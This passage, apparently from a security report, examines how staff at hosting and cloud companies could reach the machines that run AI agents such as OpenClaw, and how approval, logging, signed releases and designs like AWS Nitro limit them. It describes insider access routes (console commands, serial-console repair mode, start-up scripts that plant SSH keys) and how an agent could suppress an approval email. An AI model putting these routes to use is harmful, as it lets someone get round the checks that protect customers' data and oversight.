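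Logging in may be simple too. In a guide to running the related agent openskynet on Fly, the account holder opens a command line on the machine by typing "fly ssh console". For a managed agent, the hosting company holds the Fly account. Kilo advertises "no direct SSH" (SSH is the usual method of remote login), but the phrase appears to describe customers' access, and removing staff logins is a separate measure.

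The same control affects protections against outsiders. By default, KiloClaw asks the user to approve each shell command. The platform enforces this, so neither the agent nor a malicious message can switch it off, but an employee who can change the platform's settings presumably could.

Customers often have less power over their machine than the host does. *Hostinger Managed OpenClaw im Test* (Rentrop, 2026) notes that customers of Hostinger's managed OpenClaw service get a virtual server without root (full administrator) rights. Someone else administers the machine, even though the customer is its only user.

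#### The management chip

Using a whole physical server removes the hypervisor, but the server usually has a baseboard management controller, a small computer on the mainboard that works even when the server is switched off. Data-centre staff use it to restart the server, see its screen and install an operating system remotely. An insider could use it to start the server from their own software and read the disk. If the customer had encrypted the disk, the insider could try to alter the start-up program to capture the password the next time someone entered it.

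Many newer servers have another computer in the network card. Nvidia's BlueField cards have their own processors, memory and operating system, and cloud companies use them to enforce firewalls and keep customers' networks apart. Nanos and colleagues point out that reinstalling the server doesn't reinstall the card. A previous customer's changes to the card can therefore remain after the server is wiped. The provider's network staff control the card by design, so they can redirect the server's traffic, but they can't read the parts the agent has encrypted.

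### Encryption at rest and who holds the key

Encryption at rest makes data on a disk or in a database unreadable without a key. Kilo used LUKS, the standard disk encryption for Linux, and stated that secrets would stay unreadable even to someone with physical access to the storage. This is accurate if a technician steals a disk, but it doesn't apply to a running machine, which has already unlocked the disk.

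Kilo added another layer of protection for passwords and tokens, using two kinds of encryption. AES-256-GCM encrypts the secret with a 256-bit key and reveals any later tampering. RSA-OAEP then encrypts that key with a public key, so only the holder of the matching private key can recover it. Kilo decrypts the secrets when the customer's virtual machine starts.

Kilo's systems can restart a machine without the customer's help, so they must be able to use the private key to decrypt its secrets. Kilo says that deleting a volume also destroys its encryption keys, so the infrastructure must manage those keys too. Kilo's slogan "Your agent. Your VM. Your keys" therefore can't mean that customers alone hold the encryption keys.

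Large cloud companies let business customers hold the key themselves. Usually, the customer creates a master key in a key service that it controls. The disk has a separate data key, which the cloud company stores only encrypted with the master key. When the agent machine starts, it sends the customer's key service a request to decrypt the data key. If the customer approves, the data key goes into the machine's memory and stays there while the disk is in use.

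The data key must be released because a program can't search encrypted mail for an overdue invoice. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but they are far too slow and limited for a general-purpose agent. While the agent runs, anyone who controls the hypervisor can copy the data key from memory. They can then decrypt any copy of the disk that uses the same key, including earlier copies, even if the customer refuses all further requests.

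A customer-held key still protects backups, retired disks and stopped machines from the operator's staff, unless they have already copied the data key. The customer's key service records each request, so if the machine starts unexpectedly, there is a record outside the operator's control. The customer can also end the arrangement by withdrawing the master key, without trusting the operator to delete everything.

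These benefits are smaller for an agent than for an archive. A company might unlock an archive of old tax files twice a year, but OpenClaw keeps connections to chat services open and runs scheduled tasks at all hours. *Kiloclaw* describes it as more stable on a machine that never switches off. The accountancy firm could cut the exposure by more than half if it released the key at 8 a.m. and shut the machine down at 6 p.m., but then the agent couldn't sort mail overnight.

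Keeping a credential off the machine protects it better than encrypting it there. Anthropic's guidance on running agents describes a proxy, a separate program that receives the agent's requests and adds the credential before passing them on, so the agent never sees it. If the accountancy firm ran such a proxy in its own office, an insider at the hosting company could not copy the bank token. The insider could still send requests through the proxy while controlling the agent, but the firm could see and stop them. Kilo had planned short-lived tokens, which would have limited how long a copied credential worked.

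### The SemiAnalysis tests of GPU clouds

SemiAnalysis published its article in August 2026, after testing 32 clusters (groups of connected servers) at 25 providers between April and July. Its team looked for outdated software and faulty settings from a customer's position, using only publicly known flaws, some more than three years old. The team told every provider what it had found and either confirmed the repairs itself or received written confirmation.

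At one provider, customers shared the control system for Kubernetes, a program for managing containers. The software was at least two years out of date, and anyone on the public internet could reach every server's management agent. In an afternoon, the team built an attack that let one customer run commands in another's environment, and demonstrated it between two of its own accounts. Another customer was a well-known company that ran open models for OpenRouter users. An intruder could have read those users' prompts and altered the replies their agents acted on.

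Another provider gave the team a monitoring dashboard that wrongly showed a second customer's machine alongside the team's own. After reporting this, the team found that the dashboards separated customers only in what they displayed. The team's dashboard used a key that could read every customer's measurements and logs, and the team found data from banks, telephone companies and a national intelligence agency. Some of these customers may well have had servers to themselves, but the monitoring system collected information from all of them in one place.

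Network separation had also failed in some cases. On one cluster, the provider had set up a private partition for its customers but left the default partition active, and a standard command listed 532 machines and connections belonging to other customers and to the provider. On another cluster, the provider confirmed that one of its keys gave administrator access to every server without a password.

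That last fault bears most directly on staff. Anyone at the provider who had the key, or who stole it, could have entered all of those servers. Nanos and colleagues also list staff access to customers' logs without permission among the common design mistakes, which suggests that some providers allow it. The tests don't show how often anyone uses such access, because a customer's account doesn't show what the provider's employees do. The individual cases also don't give a failure rate for the 25 providers.

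The leading AI laboratories respond to these weaknesses by renting whole physical servers. They also insist on "zero-trust" policies, under which no person or program gets access just for being inside the network, and they generally limit the cloud operator to read-only access to their systems. SemiAnalysis attributes these practices to the number of clouds where a single mistake exposes every customer. A laboratory that rents whole servers shares no hypervisor with other customers and can install its own operating system. Read-only access lets the operator watch for overheating chips and failed disks but not change what the servers run.

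Limiting the operator to read-only access does more to stop it from steering the agent than from reading the agent's data. An operator that can view only temperatures and error counts learns little, but one that can view application logs may learn a great deal. The management chip and the network card also remain possible routes of access, and a read-only account on the operating system doesn't restrict someone who controls the hardware beneath it. The laboratories have security teams to deal with this and can dictate terms because their contracts are large, but a small accountancy firm that pays $55 a month for one virtual machine has no such team or bargaining power.

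### How dedication helps against insiders

The accountancy firm would still be better off with its own virtual machine than with a container on a shared one. An engineer who repairs one customer's agent on a shared machine logs in to a system that holds every customer's agent. The engineer could open the firm's transcripts during that work, and a basic login record would show only that an engineer had been repairing the machine.

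If each customer has a separate virtual machine, the host can give the engineer access to only the machine named in the support request. The login record then identifies both the customer and the employee. If the engineer logs in to the accountancy firm's machine on a day when the firm has reported no problem, the login stands out and the host can ask for a reason. Coinbase's monitoring caught some of its support agents in a similar way.

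The host also has to restrict its staff's access by machine. If one key opens every server, as on the cluster that SemiAnalysis tested, separate machines do not confine whoever holds it. Nor do they confine someone with access to shared monitoring or backups. A customer comparing hosts could ask whether an engineer's access covers one machine or all of them, and whether each customer's backups have a separate key.

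A dedicated physical server makes some intrusions harder to hide if the customer installs and administers the operating system. Without a login or a hypervisor, an insider usually has to restart the server or remove a disk to get the data, and the customer can notice the interruption. With a virtual machine, the operator's administrator can copy the memory or disk without stopping the machine, so the only record of it may be in the operator's own logs.

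## Removing staff logins

Staff can still access a dedicated machine, so some operators try to prevent this by removing their employees' ability to log in. Remote login through SSH gives an administrator a shell, a prompt where they can type any command. Without a shell, staff need another way in, but most systems have several.

### Three meanings of "no staff access"

A provider that advertises "no staff access" may only have forbidden its employees to log in. The login would still work for an employee willing to break the rule, and the provider could dismiss that employee only if it found out. AWS prohibits its personnel from remotely accessing customer data, even for maintenance, with some exceptions. It also says it designs its systems to prevent such access, which is a stronger promise than the prohibition.

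Other providers turn off the SSH login service or block it in the firewall, which also keeps out strangers with stolen passwords. But an employee who can change the machine's settings can turn the service back on, copy the accountancy firm's mail and turn it off again. Some hosts disable only part of the service. On a preview copy of its security page, the agent host Clawy says it disables password logins on customers' virtual machines. SSH still accepts cryptographic keys there, and a management program runs on each machine.

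The strongest way to remove staff logins is to build the system without any login mechanism. No setting can add one, so an engineer who wanted a shell would have to write and release new software.

Customers can find out which version they are buying by asking what an engineer would have to do to open a shell on their machine. The engineer might have to break a rule, change a setting or get a new release approved.

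### Access paths that remain without SSH

Many cloud providers let an account holder run a command inside a virtual machine through the control plane. Fly, the cloud company that KiloClaw uses, offers this through its API. According to Fly's *Execute Command*, a request specifies the machine and the command, and the reply contains the command's output. A single command can print a file of credentials, so an account holder doesn't need a login session to get the firm's bank token.

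Virtuozzo's *Executing commands in virtual machines* describes a similar function in a widely sold type of virtualisation software. A helper program inside the virtual machine, called a guest agent, receives commands from outside and can also transfer files. Only users with a particular role can send commands, and the commands fail if the virtual machine's administrator has disabled them or removed the guest agent. The record of each command disappears after about five to ten minutes, so an investigator would need a separate log.

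A serial console is the remote equivalent of a screen and keyboard plugged into the machine, and it works even when the machine's network is down. Logging in through it normally requires a password, but someone who also controls the start-up settings can often start the machine in a repair mode that skips the password.

A routine software update can add an unintended way to log in. Since version 256, systemd, the program that starts services on most Linux systems, can automatically offer SSH over a direct channel between a virtual machine and the computer it runs on. This happens when the virtual machine has the SSH server installed, and a network firewall doesn't filter the channel. Dahlman (2025) pointed out on a security mailing list that the official way to turn the feature off is a setting on the kernel's boot line. Logging in still requires a valid key or password, but an administrator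 who has blocked SSH on the network might wrongly believe that it is unreachable.

Staff also keep access through disk copies and the start-up settings in the control plane. For example, they can add a start-up script that installs their own SSH key, then restart the machine. Software updates remain another route, because the machine still has to receive them.

A host that wants to remove staff access therefore has to deal with all of these functions, including some that belong to the cloud company.

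### How the AWS Nitro System replaces the login

AWS has published one of the most detailed designs for a server without a staff login, the Nitro System. AWS introduced Nitro in 2017 and says it underlies every type of virtual machine that its EC2 rental service has launched since early 2018 (AWS, 2024). On conventional servers, the hypervisor often works alongside a full operating system that manages disks and networks, and administrators log in to that system to make repairs. Nitro moves most of the disk and network management to separate hardware, which leaves much less to administer on the main computer.

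AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes a server with a main board, where customers' virtual machines run, and one or more Nitro cards with their own processors and software. The cards handle storage, networking and management, and they encrypt disks and much of the network traffic. The encryption keys exist unencrypted only in the cards' temporary memory, which neither AWS employees nor customers' programs can read.

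When the server is turned on, a card called the Nitro Controller starts first. Each stage of its start-up software checks the next. If a check finds a change, the remaining data stays encrypted and the server goes out of service. The Nitro Controller then checks the software of the main board and the baseboard management controller. Until these checks succeed, a separate security chip holds the main processors in reset. The chip also sits between the baseboard management controller and the main processors and can block traffic between them, which limits one of the hardware routes that remain on an ordinary physical server.

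The Nitro Controller next loads a signed copy of the hypervisor from a read-only drive. This hypervisor starts and stops virtual machines, divides memory and processors among them, and assigns devices. It has no shell, no network software and no general file system. If code inside the hypervisor tries to initiate contact with the cards, the cards reject the attempt and raise an alarm.

AWS engineers manage the server by sending commands to the controller over a private network. The controller checks who or what sent each command and whether the sender is allowed to run it, and it logs every request. The commands perform tasks such as starting or terminating a virtual machine and collecting operating data. According to AWS, none of them gives an engineer access to customer data, and even its most privileged employees have no other way to access the server.

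An engineer could still misuse the commands to interrupt a customer's service. The security consultancy NCC Group, which reviewed the design, concluded that the damage would resemble a minor hardware failure. Quotas also limit how many servers one person can affect. Someone like Muneeb Akhter, who deleted databases after Opexus dismissed him, might therefore cause an outage, but it would affect fewer customers.

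AWS acknowledges that the design makes some repairs harder. Occasionally a fault is too subtle to diagnose with the available commands, and nobody can log in to the affected server. AWS then has to work with the customer to reproduce the fault on separate test hardware.

### The NCC Group review

AWS hired NCC Group in the last quarter of 2022 to check its claims about Nitro. NCC did the work in early 2023 and published the result on May 3 as Redford's *Public Report*. The full report, by Redford and Kuan (2023), also has a German edition, *Bewertung der Sicherheitsaussagen bezüglich der AWS Nitro System APIs*.

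The reviewers looked at the management commands, who can use them, and how AWS writes and releases Nitro software. They considered what a system administrator, a Nitro developer or another employee could do. They also looked for other ways into the servers, including any emergency procedure for bypassing the restrictions, and found none in the design.

AWS had made seven claims, and NCC found that the design fully supported all of them. Liguori, in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, gives the English wording, which comes to this:

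- Employees have no mechanism for logging in to the server.
- The management commands cannot reach customer content on it.
- Employees have no mechanism for reading content on the server's own storage or on encrypted network disks.
- Employees have no mechanism for reading encrypted network traffic.
- Every use of the management commands requires authentication and authorisation.
- The system logs every use of them.
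- Servers run only tested, signed software from a controlled deployment service, and no employee can put code on them directly.

Redford and Kuan worked mainly from interviews with senior Nitro engineers, internal documents and shared screens. They did not test running servers or review in detail how AWS had built particular components. They also left out the hypervisor, the software on the cards, the wider EC2 control plane and the physical security of the data centres. NCC could not confirm that what AWS told it was accurate or that the finished system matched the design.

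A review like this can reveal that a design includes a master key or an emergency login, but not that a programmer left a test login in the finished product or that one group of servers runs an old version. The SemiAnalysis tests of GPU clouds, by contrast, found faults in real systems but could reveal little about what the providers' employees were able to do.

The design review is the more informative of the two on staff access, because customers have almost no way to investigate it themselves. Tests by someone with an AWS administrator's account would make the review more convincing. According to Redford and Kuan, AWS's internal attack team had tested the monitoring of the management commands and found it effective, but an internal team is not independent. The review describes the system as it was in early 2023, and AWS has changed Nitro since.

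### The contract and the proof

AWS has written the restriction into its contract with customers. Section 96 of the May 2026 AWS Service Terms states that AWS personnel have no technical means to read, copy, extract or modify customer content on a Nitro virtual machine. The promise also covers encrypted disks attached to the machine, but the section doesn't mention unencrypted disks, which customers can still use. The terms exclude labels, resource names and access rules from the definition of customer content, so the promise wouldn't cover client names that a host put in its machine labels.

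AWS advertises that its employees have no way in, and its contract makes that claim legally binding. If an employee did have access, AWS would be in breach of contract and subject to a legal penalty, but a customer would first have to learn of the breach.

More recent work covers part of what NCC left out. In 2026, AWS released the Nitro Isolation Engine, a small program that separates virtual machines from one another and from the rest of the hypervisor. InfoQ (2026) reported its general availability in June, on machines with Amazon's Graviton5 processor. When AWS announced the engine, Mulligan (2025) explained in *Nitro Isolation Engine* that it sits beneath the hypervisor and controls the tables that determine which physical memory each virtual machine can use. The rest of the hypervisor has to send requests to the engine and cannot read customers' memory directly.

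Becker, Chong and colleagues (2026) proved that the engine behaves as its specification requires. They used Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, and their models and proofs run to about 330,000 lines. The proof covers every sequence of events within its scope, whereas testing can try only some of them.

The proof also establishes confidentiality and integrity. Confidentiality here means that an observer outside a virtual machine sees the same thing whatever private data the machine holds, apart from information the design deliberately releases. If the accountancy firm's agent had a different bank token in memory, for example, nothing visible from outside would change. Integrity means that operations on one virtual machine leave the private data of the others unchanged. The team also proved that the verified code never crashes through a programming error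 or touches memory it shouldn't.

The verified functions include those that create, run and shut down virtual machines. Becker and colleagues had not yet verified the management of attached devices or most of the handling of interrupts, the signals devices send when they need the processor to respond. Saidi notes in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the proof also assumes that the hardware works correctly, and so does the compiler that turns the source code into a runnable program. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the code and the proofs.

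The proof greatly reduces the chance that a bug in the verified functions exposes the firm's data. It protects less against an insider who can replace the program, because it applies only to the code the team verified.

### Operator access in Amazon's newest inference engine

AWS has extended the approach to language models. In December 2025 it described Mantle, the new engine that runs models for its Bedrock service. The older Bedrock rules gave each employee access only to the systems a task required, for as long as the task required it, and logged that access. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* describes a stricter design, in which employees have no mechanism for signing in to the computers or reading prompts and replies.

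AWS did not install SSH, serial consoles or Session Manager (its tool for running remote commands) in Mantle. Software updates need a valid signature before they can be deployed, and the hardware provides signed evidence of what is running. AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* confirms that both Bedrock endpoints now use Mantle, so the design covers every Bedrock model.

If the accountancy firm's agent used one of Anthropic's models through Bedrock, this design would prevent Amazon and Anthropic employees from reading its prompts. That is a considerable improvement on a service whose engineers can read prompts in a log. But the description of the design comes from AWS, and the NCC review of Nitro predates Mantle. Software can also still examine the prompts, and AWS's terms provide for automated abuse detection in services that use Bedrock.

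AWS also says that no operator "from AWS, the customer, or a model provider" can access the data anywhere in the flow. For an AI agent, this can apply only after the prompt leaves the agent machine, because that machine's administrators can still read it there.

### When the agent host is the cloud company's customer

Suppose the accountancy firm buys its agent from a small hosting company that rents virtual machines from AWS. AWS's customer is then the hosting company, although the firm thinks of itself as the customer. Nitro keeps AWS's employees out of the virtual machine but leaves the hosting company in full control of it.

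The host's engineers can install SSH on the machine, or use the serial console that AWS gives customers for fixing start-up or network problems. They can also copy the disk and open the copy on another machine in the same account. None of this would break AWS's promises. The host could truthfully advertise that its service runs on servers with no operator access, and the firm could easily take this to mean that the host's own engineers have no access.

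| Action | AWS employee | Host's employee |
|---|---|---|
| Log in to the physical server | No mechanism, according to AWS | No |
| Open a shell in the firm's virtual machine | No, unless the host allows it | Yes, unless the host has removed every route |
| Read a copy of the encrypted disk | No mechanism, according to AWS | Yes, with sufficient rights in the host's account |
| Change the agent's instructions | No | Yes, with write access |
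| Interrupt the service | Yes, within limits | Yes |
| Release new software | For the server and hypervisor, through a controlled process | For the agent machine, through the host's own process |

The contract has the same gap, because AWS makes its promise to the hosting company and the firm has to rely on whatever the hosting company promises. AWS offers an isolated compartment, called a Nitro Enclave, for keeping a customer's own administrators away from sensitive data, but the host would have to design its service around it.

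The same problem exists at Fly, where the documentation describes several ways for an account holder to enter a running machine. *fly ssh console* can open a shell or run a single command. *fly ssh* can issue new login credentials, copy files to and from the machine, and list the login certificates already issued. The list is useful to an auditor, although the host would have to show it to the firm. Account holders can also run commands without SSH, through the function in *Execute Command* or its equivalent in *fly machine*.

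Fly puts its own SSH server, called hallpass, in each machine. In *Disable ssh?*, an older thread on Fly's forum, a user asked how to turn SSH off, because anyone with SSH access could read the secrets in a program's settings. The reply was that Fly had no built-in way to turn it off. The only suggestion was to overwrite hallpass with a dummy program after start-up, but the person who suggested it wasn't sure it would work. In another older thread, *A config option to disable /.fly/hallpass?*, a user deleted the directory and stopped its processes by hand. Someone else believed that private networking also depended on hallpass. Fly may have added an option since. A host that removed hallpass would also have to check whether the separate command function still worked.

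Because Kilo holds the Fly account for KiloClaw, an employee with a sufficiently powerful Fly token could run commands on a user's machine unless Kilo has blocked this. Outside firms test Fly's infrastructure every year, according to *Kiloclaw*, but those tests can't show who at Kilo holds such a token.

A host can at least limit the tokens its staff use. *HTTPS API*, from the machine provider exe.dev, describes how an account holder can create a token that permits only SSH commands to one named virtual machine and expires after 30 days. Similar tokens would let an agent host confine each support engineer to one customer's machine, though the engineer would still have full access to it.

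To remove employees' access entirely, the host would have to leave SSH and guest agents out of its machines and deny employees the cloud's command, console and disk-copy functions. Only an automated release system would then hold powerful rights in the cloud account, and employees could reach the machines only by changing what it releases.

### The update path

A host that has closed every other route for staff access must still send software to its agent machines, because Linux and OpenClaw need security fixes. Anyone who can put code into a release can add a login, or make the agent forward the firm's data without one. Staff access therefore stays removed only as long as the people who control releases choose not to restore it.

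The argument also applies to Nitro. AWS can replace the hypervisor and update the Nitro cards on a running server with almost no effect on customers' virtual machines. This lets AWS fix security flaws quickly without interrupting anyone's work, but for the same reason, customers would be unlikely to notice a harmful update.

Removing logins is still useful, most of all against an employee acting alone. An engineer with SSH can read the firm's mail alone, on impulse, in a few minutes. To do the same through a release, the engineer has to write the code, get it past colleagues and leave a copy in the company's records. The Google engineer who looked into teenagers' accounts in 2010 would probably not have gone to that trouble. Removing logins does much less when management wants the access, or when a court orders the company to provide it and the colleagues cooperate.

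How much protection remains depends on how hard it is to release harmful code.

#### Signed builds and shared approval

With signed builds, a machine installs only software that has a valid digital signature from the provider. A technician with physical access, or an intruder on the network, can't produce that signature without the signing key. The signature shows that a holder of the key approved the software, but not that the software is safe, so an employee who can sign releases without anyone else's approval can sign a harmful one.

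Providers can therefore require several people to approve a change. AWS does this for EKS, its managed Kubernetes service. According to AWS's *Amazon Elastic Kubernetes Service gets independent affirmation of its zero operator access*, more than one person must review and approve every change to the staff's management commands, and new software can reach the control machines only through a trusted release system. NCC reviewed that architecture too and found no gaps that would directly compromise AWS's claims.

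Redford and Kuan concluded that Nitro's release process gives malicious people, even Nitro developers, no opportunity to insert unauthorised functions. That is a strong conclusion to draw from interviews and documents. They based it partly on the incentives AWS gives its authorised employees to prevent such abuse. Such incentives can fail when an outsider offers employees more, as Saudi Arabia did at Twitter. Shared approval is the better safeguard because a briber has to recruit a second person or hope that the reviewer misses a few lines in a long change.

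#### Public logs of releases

A provider can also record every release in a public log that it can add to but not secretly edit. Each entry contains a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the software, which changes if the software does. The agent machine installs a release only if its fingerprint is in the log. An insider who built a special version for the accountancy firm would have to publish its fingerprint, and anyone watching the log could ask what the extra release was for.

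Outsiders can't tell from the log what the software does. They need the source code and a way to build it themselves and get the same fingerprint. A host that keeps its code private could limit this to auditors. The firm would also need evidence that its machine checks the log. Remote attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement of which code it is running, can provide that evidence.

AWS EKS customers who enable audit logs can see every action that AWS personnel take through the cluster's programming interface. An agent host could likewise show a firm each management command that the host's staff sent to the firm's machine. Even a firm without software expertise could then ask why someone had restarted its agent at 3 a.m.

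#### Updates that the customer approves

The host could also let the firm decide when to install each release. This would stop an insider from changing the agent overnight, and the firm could wait a week to see whether anyone else reported a problem. But probably no one at a 40-person accountancy firm could judge the code, so in practice the firm would approve whatever the host sent.

Waiting also leaves known flaws open to outsiders, and the intruder at NEAR AI got in through a software flaw. A host could install urgent fixes immediately and let customers delay the rest, but an insider would then label the harmful release urgent. Customer approval makes most sense for organisations that have their own security staff or pay an outside firm to examine releases.

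#### Working without a privileged shell

A host can give its support staff a fixed set of commands in place of a shell, as AWS does with Nitro. An employee could restart the agent, check whether its disk is full or test its connection to WhatsApp, but could not open a transcript. The host has to write each command and make sure its output contains no customer data. Error messages need particular care because they often quote the text that caused the error.

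Support is slower when a problem falls outside the list. If the firm's agent stops answering because of one badly formatted message, an engineer with a shell could find and delete the message within minutes. Without the shell, the firm might have to find it by following the host's instructions, or agree to let the host reproduce the fault on a test machine. A machine that won't start is harder still to fix, because the host may have to rebuild it and attach the old disk, and no one can look at the disk's contents if that fails.

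AWS says it has to test its software especially thoroughly before release because its engineers can't repair it in place. AWS can spread the cost of that testing over millions of customers. A small agent host has the same kinds of faults and far fewer people to prepare for them, so it will be tempted to keep one login for cases its commands can't handle.

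## Approval, logging and contracts for staff who keep access

A host that keeps a login for difficult repairs can still control who uses it, why and for how long. Several large providers publish rules for this, and an agent host could combine them into one procedure. Suppose the accountancy firm's agent has stopped answering, the host's fixed commands haven't helped, and a bookkeeper opens a support ticket.

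### One ticket, from request to record

The host should give as few people as possible standing access, which works at any time without a request. Microsoft says none of its staff have standing access to customer content in Microsoft 365. Google Cloud also denies its staff access by default. GitLab, which hosts software projects, allows some standing access. Its *Identity and Access Management (IAM) v3* explains that employees who need permanent administrator rights, including some in customer support, get a second account for that work. An outsider who steals such an employee's everyday password doesn't get the administrator rights, but a dishonest employee can use both accounts.

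An engineer at the firm's host decides that someone has to look inside the machine and asks for access. Microsoft's Customer Lockbox requires the engineer to give the customer's name, the ticket number, the service concerned, and the start and expected length of the access. Google's tools also check the stated reason. According to Google Cloud, staff can't open customer data by citing a closed ticket or one they aren't working on. An engineer who was just curious about the firm would have to wait until the firm reported a problem and then get assigned to the ticket.

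A second person at the provider then reviews the request. In Microsoft 365, engineers can't review their own requests. In the version of Customer Lockbox for Azure, Microsoft's cloud, software evaluates the request first, and an internal approver reviews it only if the rules for that kind of access require it.

Next, the firm gets an email, and someone there with the right role signs in to approve or refuse. On Azure, the approver can open the original ticket and might ask why an engineer wants the whole disk when the complaint was about a WhatsApp connection. If nobody answers, the request expires after 12 hours in Microsoft 365 and after four days on Azure. This keeps the engineer out by default, but the agent stays broken if the firm's only approver is on holiday. Customers of both services have to switch the feature on.

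Because the firm's agent reads mail, someone who controls it could use it to delete the notification from the approver's mailbox or, if the agent also has the approver's login, to approve the request. The approver should use an account that the agent can't open.

Once the customer agrees, the engineer gets access for a limited time. Microsoft 365 allows at most four hours, provides a set of pre-approved commands and withdraws the permission automatically. Google Cloud's equivalent lets the customer revoke an approval early, according to its *Overview of Access Approval*.

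GitLab also limits what its staff may open. Before support engineers receive an administrator account, they must confirm that they will use it only for a ticket or incident and will look at customer data only if the customer has sent a direct link to it. The accountancy firm could similarly point the engineer to one faulty message, though a written rule wouldn't stop the engineer from opening others.

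Time limits on staff access protect an agent less well than a mailbox, because a copied bank token or an altered instruction would still work after the access expired. After each repair made under temporary access, the firm should replace the credentials on the machine and compare the instruction files with an earlier copy.

Finally, the provider gives the firm a record of the engineer's actions. Microsoft 365 lists each action under the name "Microsoft Operator", with its time and type and the network address of the engineer's computer. Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Transparency* describes entries with the affected resource, the action, the reason, and the employee's location, employer and job category. Neither company's description of these records includes the employee's name. The bookkeeper can match the entries to the ticket and ask about any that don't fit.

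If the host rents its machines from Azure or Google Cloud, the cloud company sends its approval requests and records to the host, and these don't cover the host's own engineers. The firm benefits only if the host builds a similar procedure for its own staff.

### How much a second approver adds

A hypothetical example shows why providers value a second approver. Suppose one person in 2,000 would misuse access, honest approvers spot every dishonest request, and approvers are assigned at random. Misuse then requires a dishonest requester and a dishonest approver, and the probability of pairing them is 1/2,000 × 1/2,000, or one in four million. In four million pairings, about 2,000 would involve a dishonest requester, and honest approvers would stop all but one of those requests.

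Real approvers are less careful. Someone who sees thirty routine requests a day gets used to clicking "approve", and a dishonest engineer can attach a genuine ticket. If honest approvers approve one dishonest request in ten, about 200 of the 2,000 succeed.

Engineers may also be able to choose who approves their requests. Suppose a dishonest engineer has 40 possible approvers, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance of being willing to collude, and knows which ones are willing. The probability that at least one is willing is 1 − (1,999/2,000)^40, or about 2%, which is about 40 times the chance with a random approver. Friendships and family ties raise this probability further. Opexus employed twin brothers, and one twin's approval of the other's request would hardly have been an independent check.

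Approval software works with accounts and can't always verify who is using them. If two administrators share their passwords, or one engineer has two accounts treated as separate people, the same person can make a request and approve it. GitLab forbids its staff to share credentials. It has also found that a ticked checkbox on a form is weak evidence of approval, because anyone can tick it and someone then has to check who did. It prefers a button that works only for the authorised approver, who has already logged in.

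| How approval works | Requests in which misuse succeeds |
|---|---|
| Random approver who checks everything | 1 in 4,000,000 |
| Requester chooses among 40 approvers | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Random approver who misses one dishonest request in ten | About 1 in 20,000 |
| One person controls both accounts | 1 in 2,000 |

A host can make approvers more independent by having software choose them from another team. According to GitLab's *Identity Architecture Boundaries*, its administrators start with read-only rights and need a second person's verification to take on a more powerful role temporarily. Independent approval will be much harder for a host with four engineers who share an office.

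### Access without the customer's approval

All of these systems have exceptions. The most common is emergency access, which is normally closed but can be opened by staff for a stated reason, for a limited time and on record. On Azure, Microsoft doesn't ask for the customer's approval when it must act urgently to restore a service, prevent data loss, or investigate a security or abuse incident. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent analyst firm, also warned in April that Microsoft could bypass Lockbox for emergency or legal reasons.

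Google's software can approve a request automatically during an urgent outage and marks the request as auto-approved in the customer's history. Google turns off automatic approval for customers of two of its packages designed for stricter European or national data rules. Other customers can require that each approval be signed with a key they manage in Google's key service or an outside one.

Staff may also see customer data by accident. Microsoft gives the example of a network team that records traffic to find a fault and captures some customer data along with it. This doesn't trigger a Lockbox request either.

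Legal demands bypass approval at both companies. Microsoft says it tries to redirect the authorities to the customer, and Google notifies the customer if the law allows it. If the law forbids notice, Google also leaves the access out of the customer's log, according to Google Cloud's *Access Transparency exclusions*.

The exception for abuse investigations matters most for agents. An agent that sends hundreds of messages overnight or runs unfamiliar scripts can look like an attacker, so staff may have a plausible reason to look inside without asking. A dishonest employee would have good reason to describe snooping as an abuse investigation. A host could alert a second person as soon as anyone opens emergency access, close it after a fixed time and tell the customer within a day. The firm could also ask how often the host used emergency access in the past year.

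### Providers' rules on reading customer content

The model services' rules on staff access depend on the product. For personal Claude accounts, Anthropic says that employees can't read conversations unless the user shares them as feedback or the company needs to review them under its usage policy. When Anthropic retains business customers' prompts for its most capable models, no employee can read them by default, and Anthropic allows human review only through a controlled route, for example after an automated system has flagged something.

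Customers who use Enterprise Frontier Safeguards can take over that review. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the automated systems send flags to the customer's own staff, and no one at Anthropic has to read the content. A bank has trained people for this work, but the accountancy firm would have to find someone who could judge whether a flagged prompt was dangerous.

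OpenAI's rules allow staff broader access to data from its API, the interface that programs such as agents use, than to ChatGPT Enterprise conversations. The API rule, which ConductAtlas archived in July 2026, lets authorised employees access stored business data for engineering support, abuse investigations and legal compliance, and specialised contractors may also have access. According to Usercentrics, a privacy software company, employees may open ChatGPT Enterprise conversations only to resolve incidents, to recover them with the user's permission, or if the law requires it. A firm that has read the ChatGPT Enterprise rule might wrongly assume that it also covers an agent that uses the API.

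OpenAI says its staff can't review customer content under zero data retention, except for flagged images that it has to report. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, in which software looks for misuse across many related requests. OpenAI receives only the type and severity of an alert. The content stays on the customer's infrastructure. A version still under development in August would instead keep it on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with a key that the customer controls.

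Independent hosts may publish much less. Kilo's *Security and compliance for governed AI coding*, which covers its coding products, offers business customers audit logs, an incident notification process, and no retention of prompts on paid plans. It gives no rule about when Kilo's staff may read customers' stored data. The firm should ask any host for such a rule in writing, because without one it would struggle to show that a host employee who read its transcripts had done anything prohibited.

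### Detecting and deterring misuse

Logs help people detect misuse that approvals and time limits didn't prevent. Anthropic's *Access Transparency* describes a log that records each time an employee views a business customer's prompts or responses but doesn't change what employees may access. Each entry gives the employee's team, a reason such as a safety review, and the message's identifier. If the customer's agent keeps its own list of identifiers, the customer can find out exactly which prompt the employee read.

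The record can take two business days to arrive, so the firm might not learn until Tuesday that someone read a prompt on Friday. Customers have to ask Anthropic for the feature. It doesn't cover, for example, files stored through Anthropic's file service or models bought through Amazon Bedrock.

Detection also requires someone to read the log. Microsoft 365 has no built-in alert for approved requests, so the firm would have to check the log itself or set up an alert in another Microsoft product, and a busy office may not do either. Google's own monitoring software compares staff activity with known warning signs, and a security team separate from the engineers investigates suspected violations.

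Deterrence depends on what employees expect to happen if they are caught. GitLab can dismiss staff who break its rules, and Google refers extreme cases to the police. GitLab also says publicly that it has hidden monitoring in sensitive areas, where other teams check an administrator's actions against tickets and ask the administrator to confirm them. Employees know the monitoring exists, but those who don't run it can't easily plan around it.

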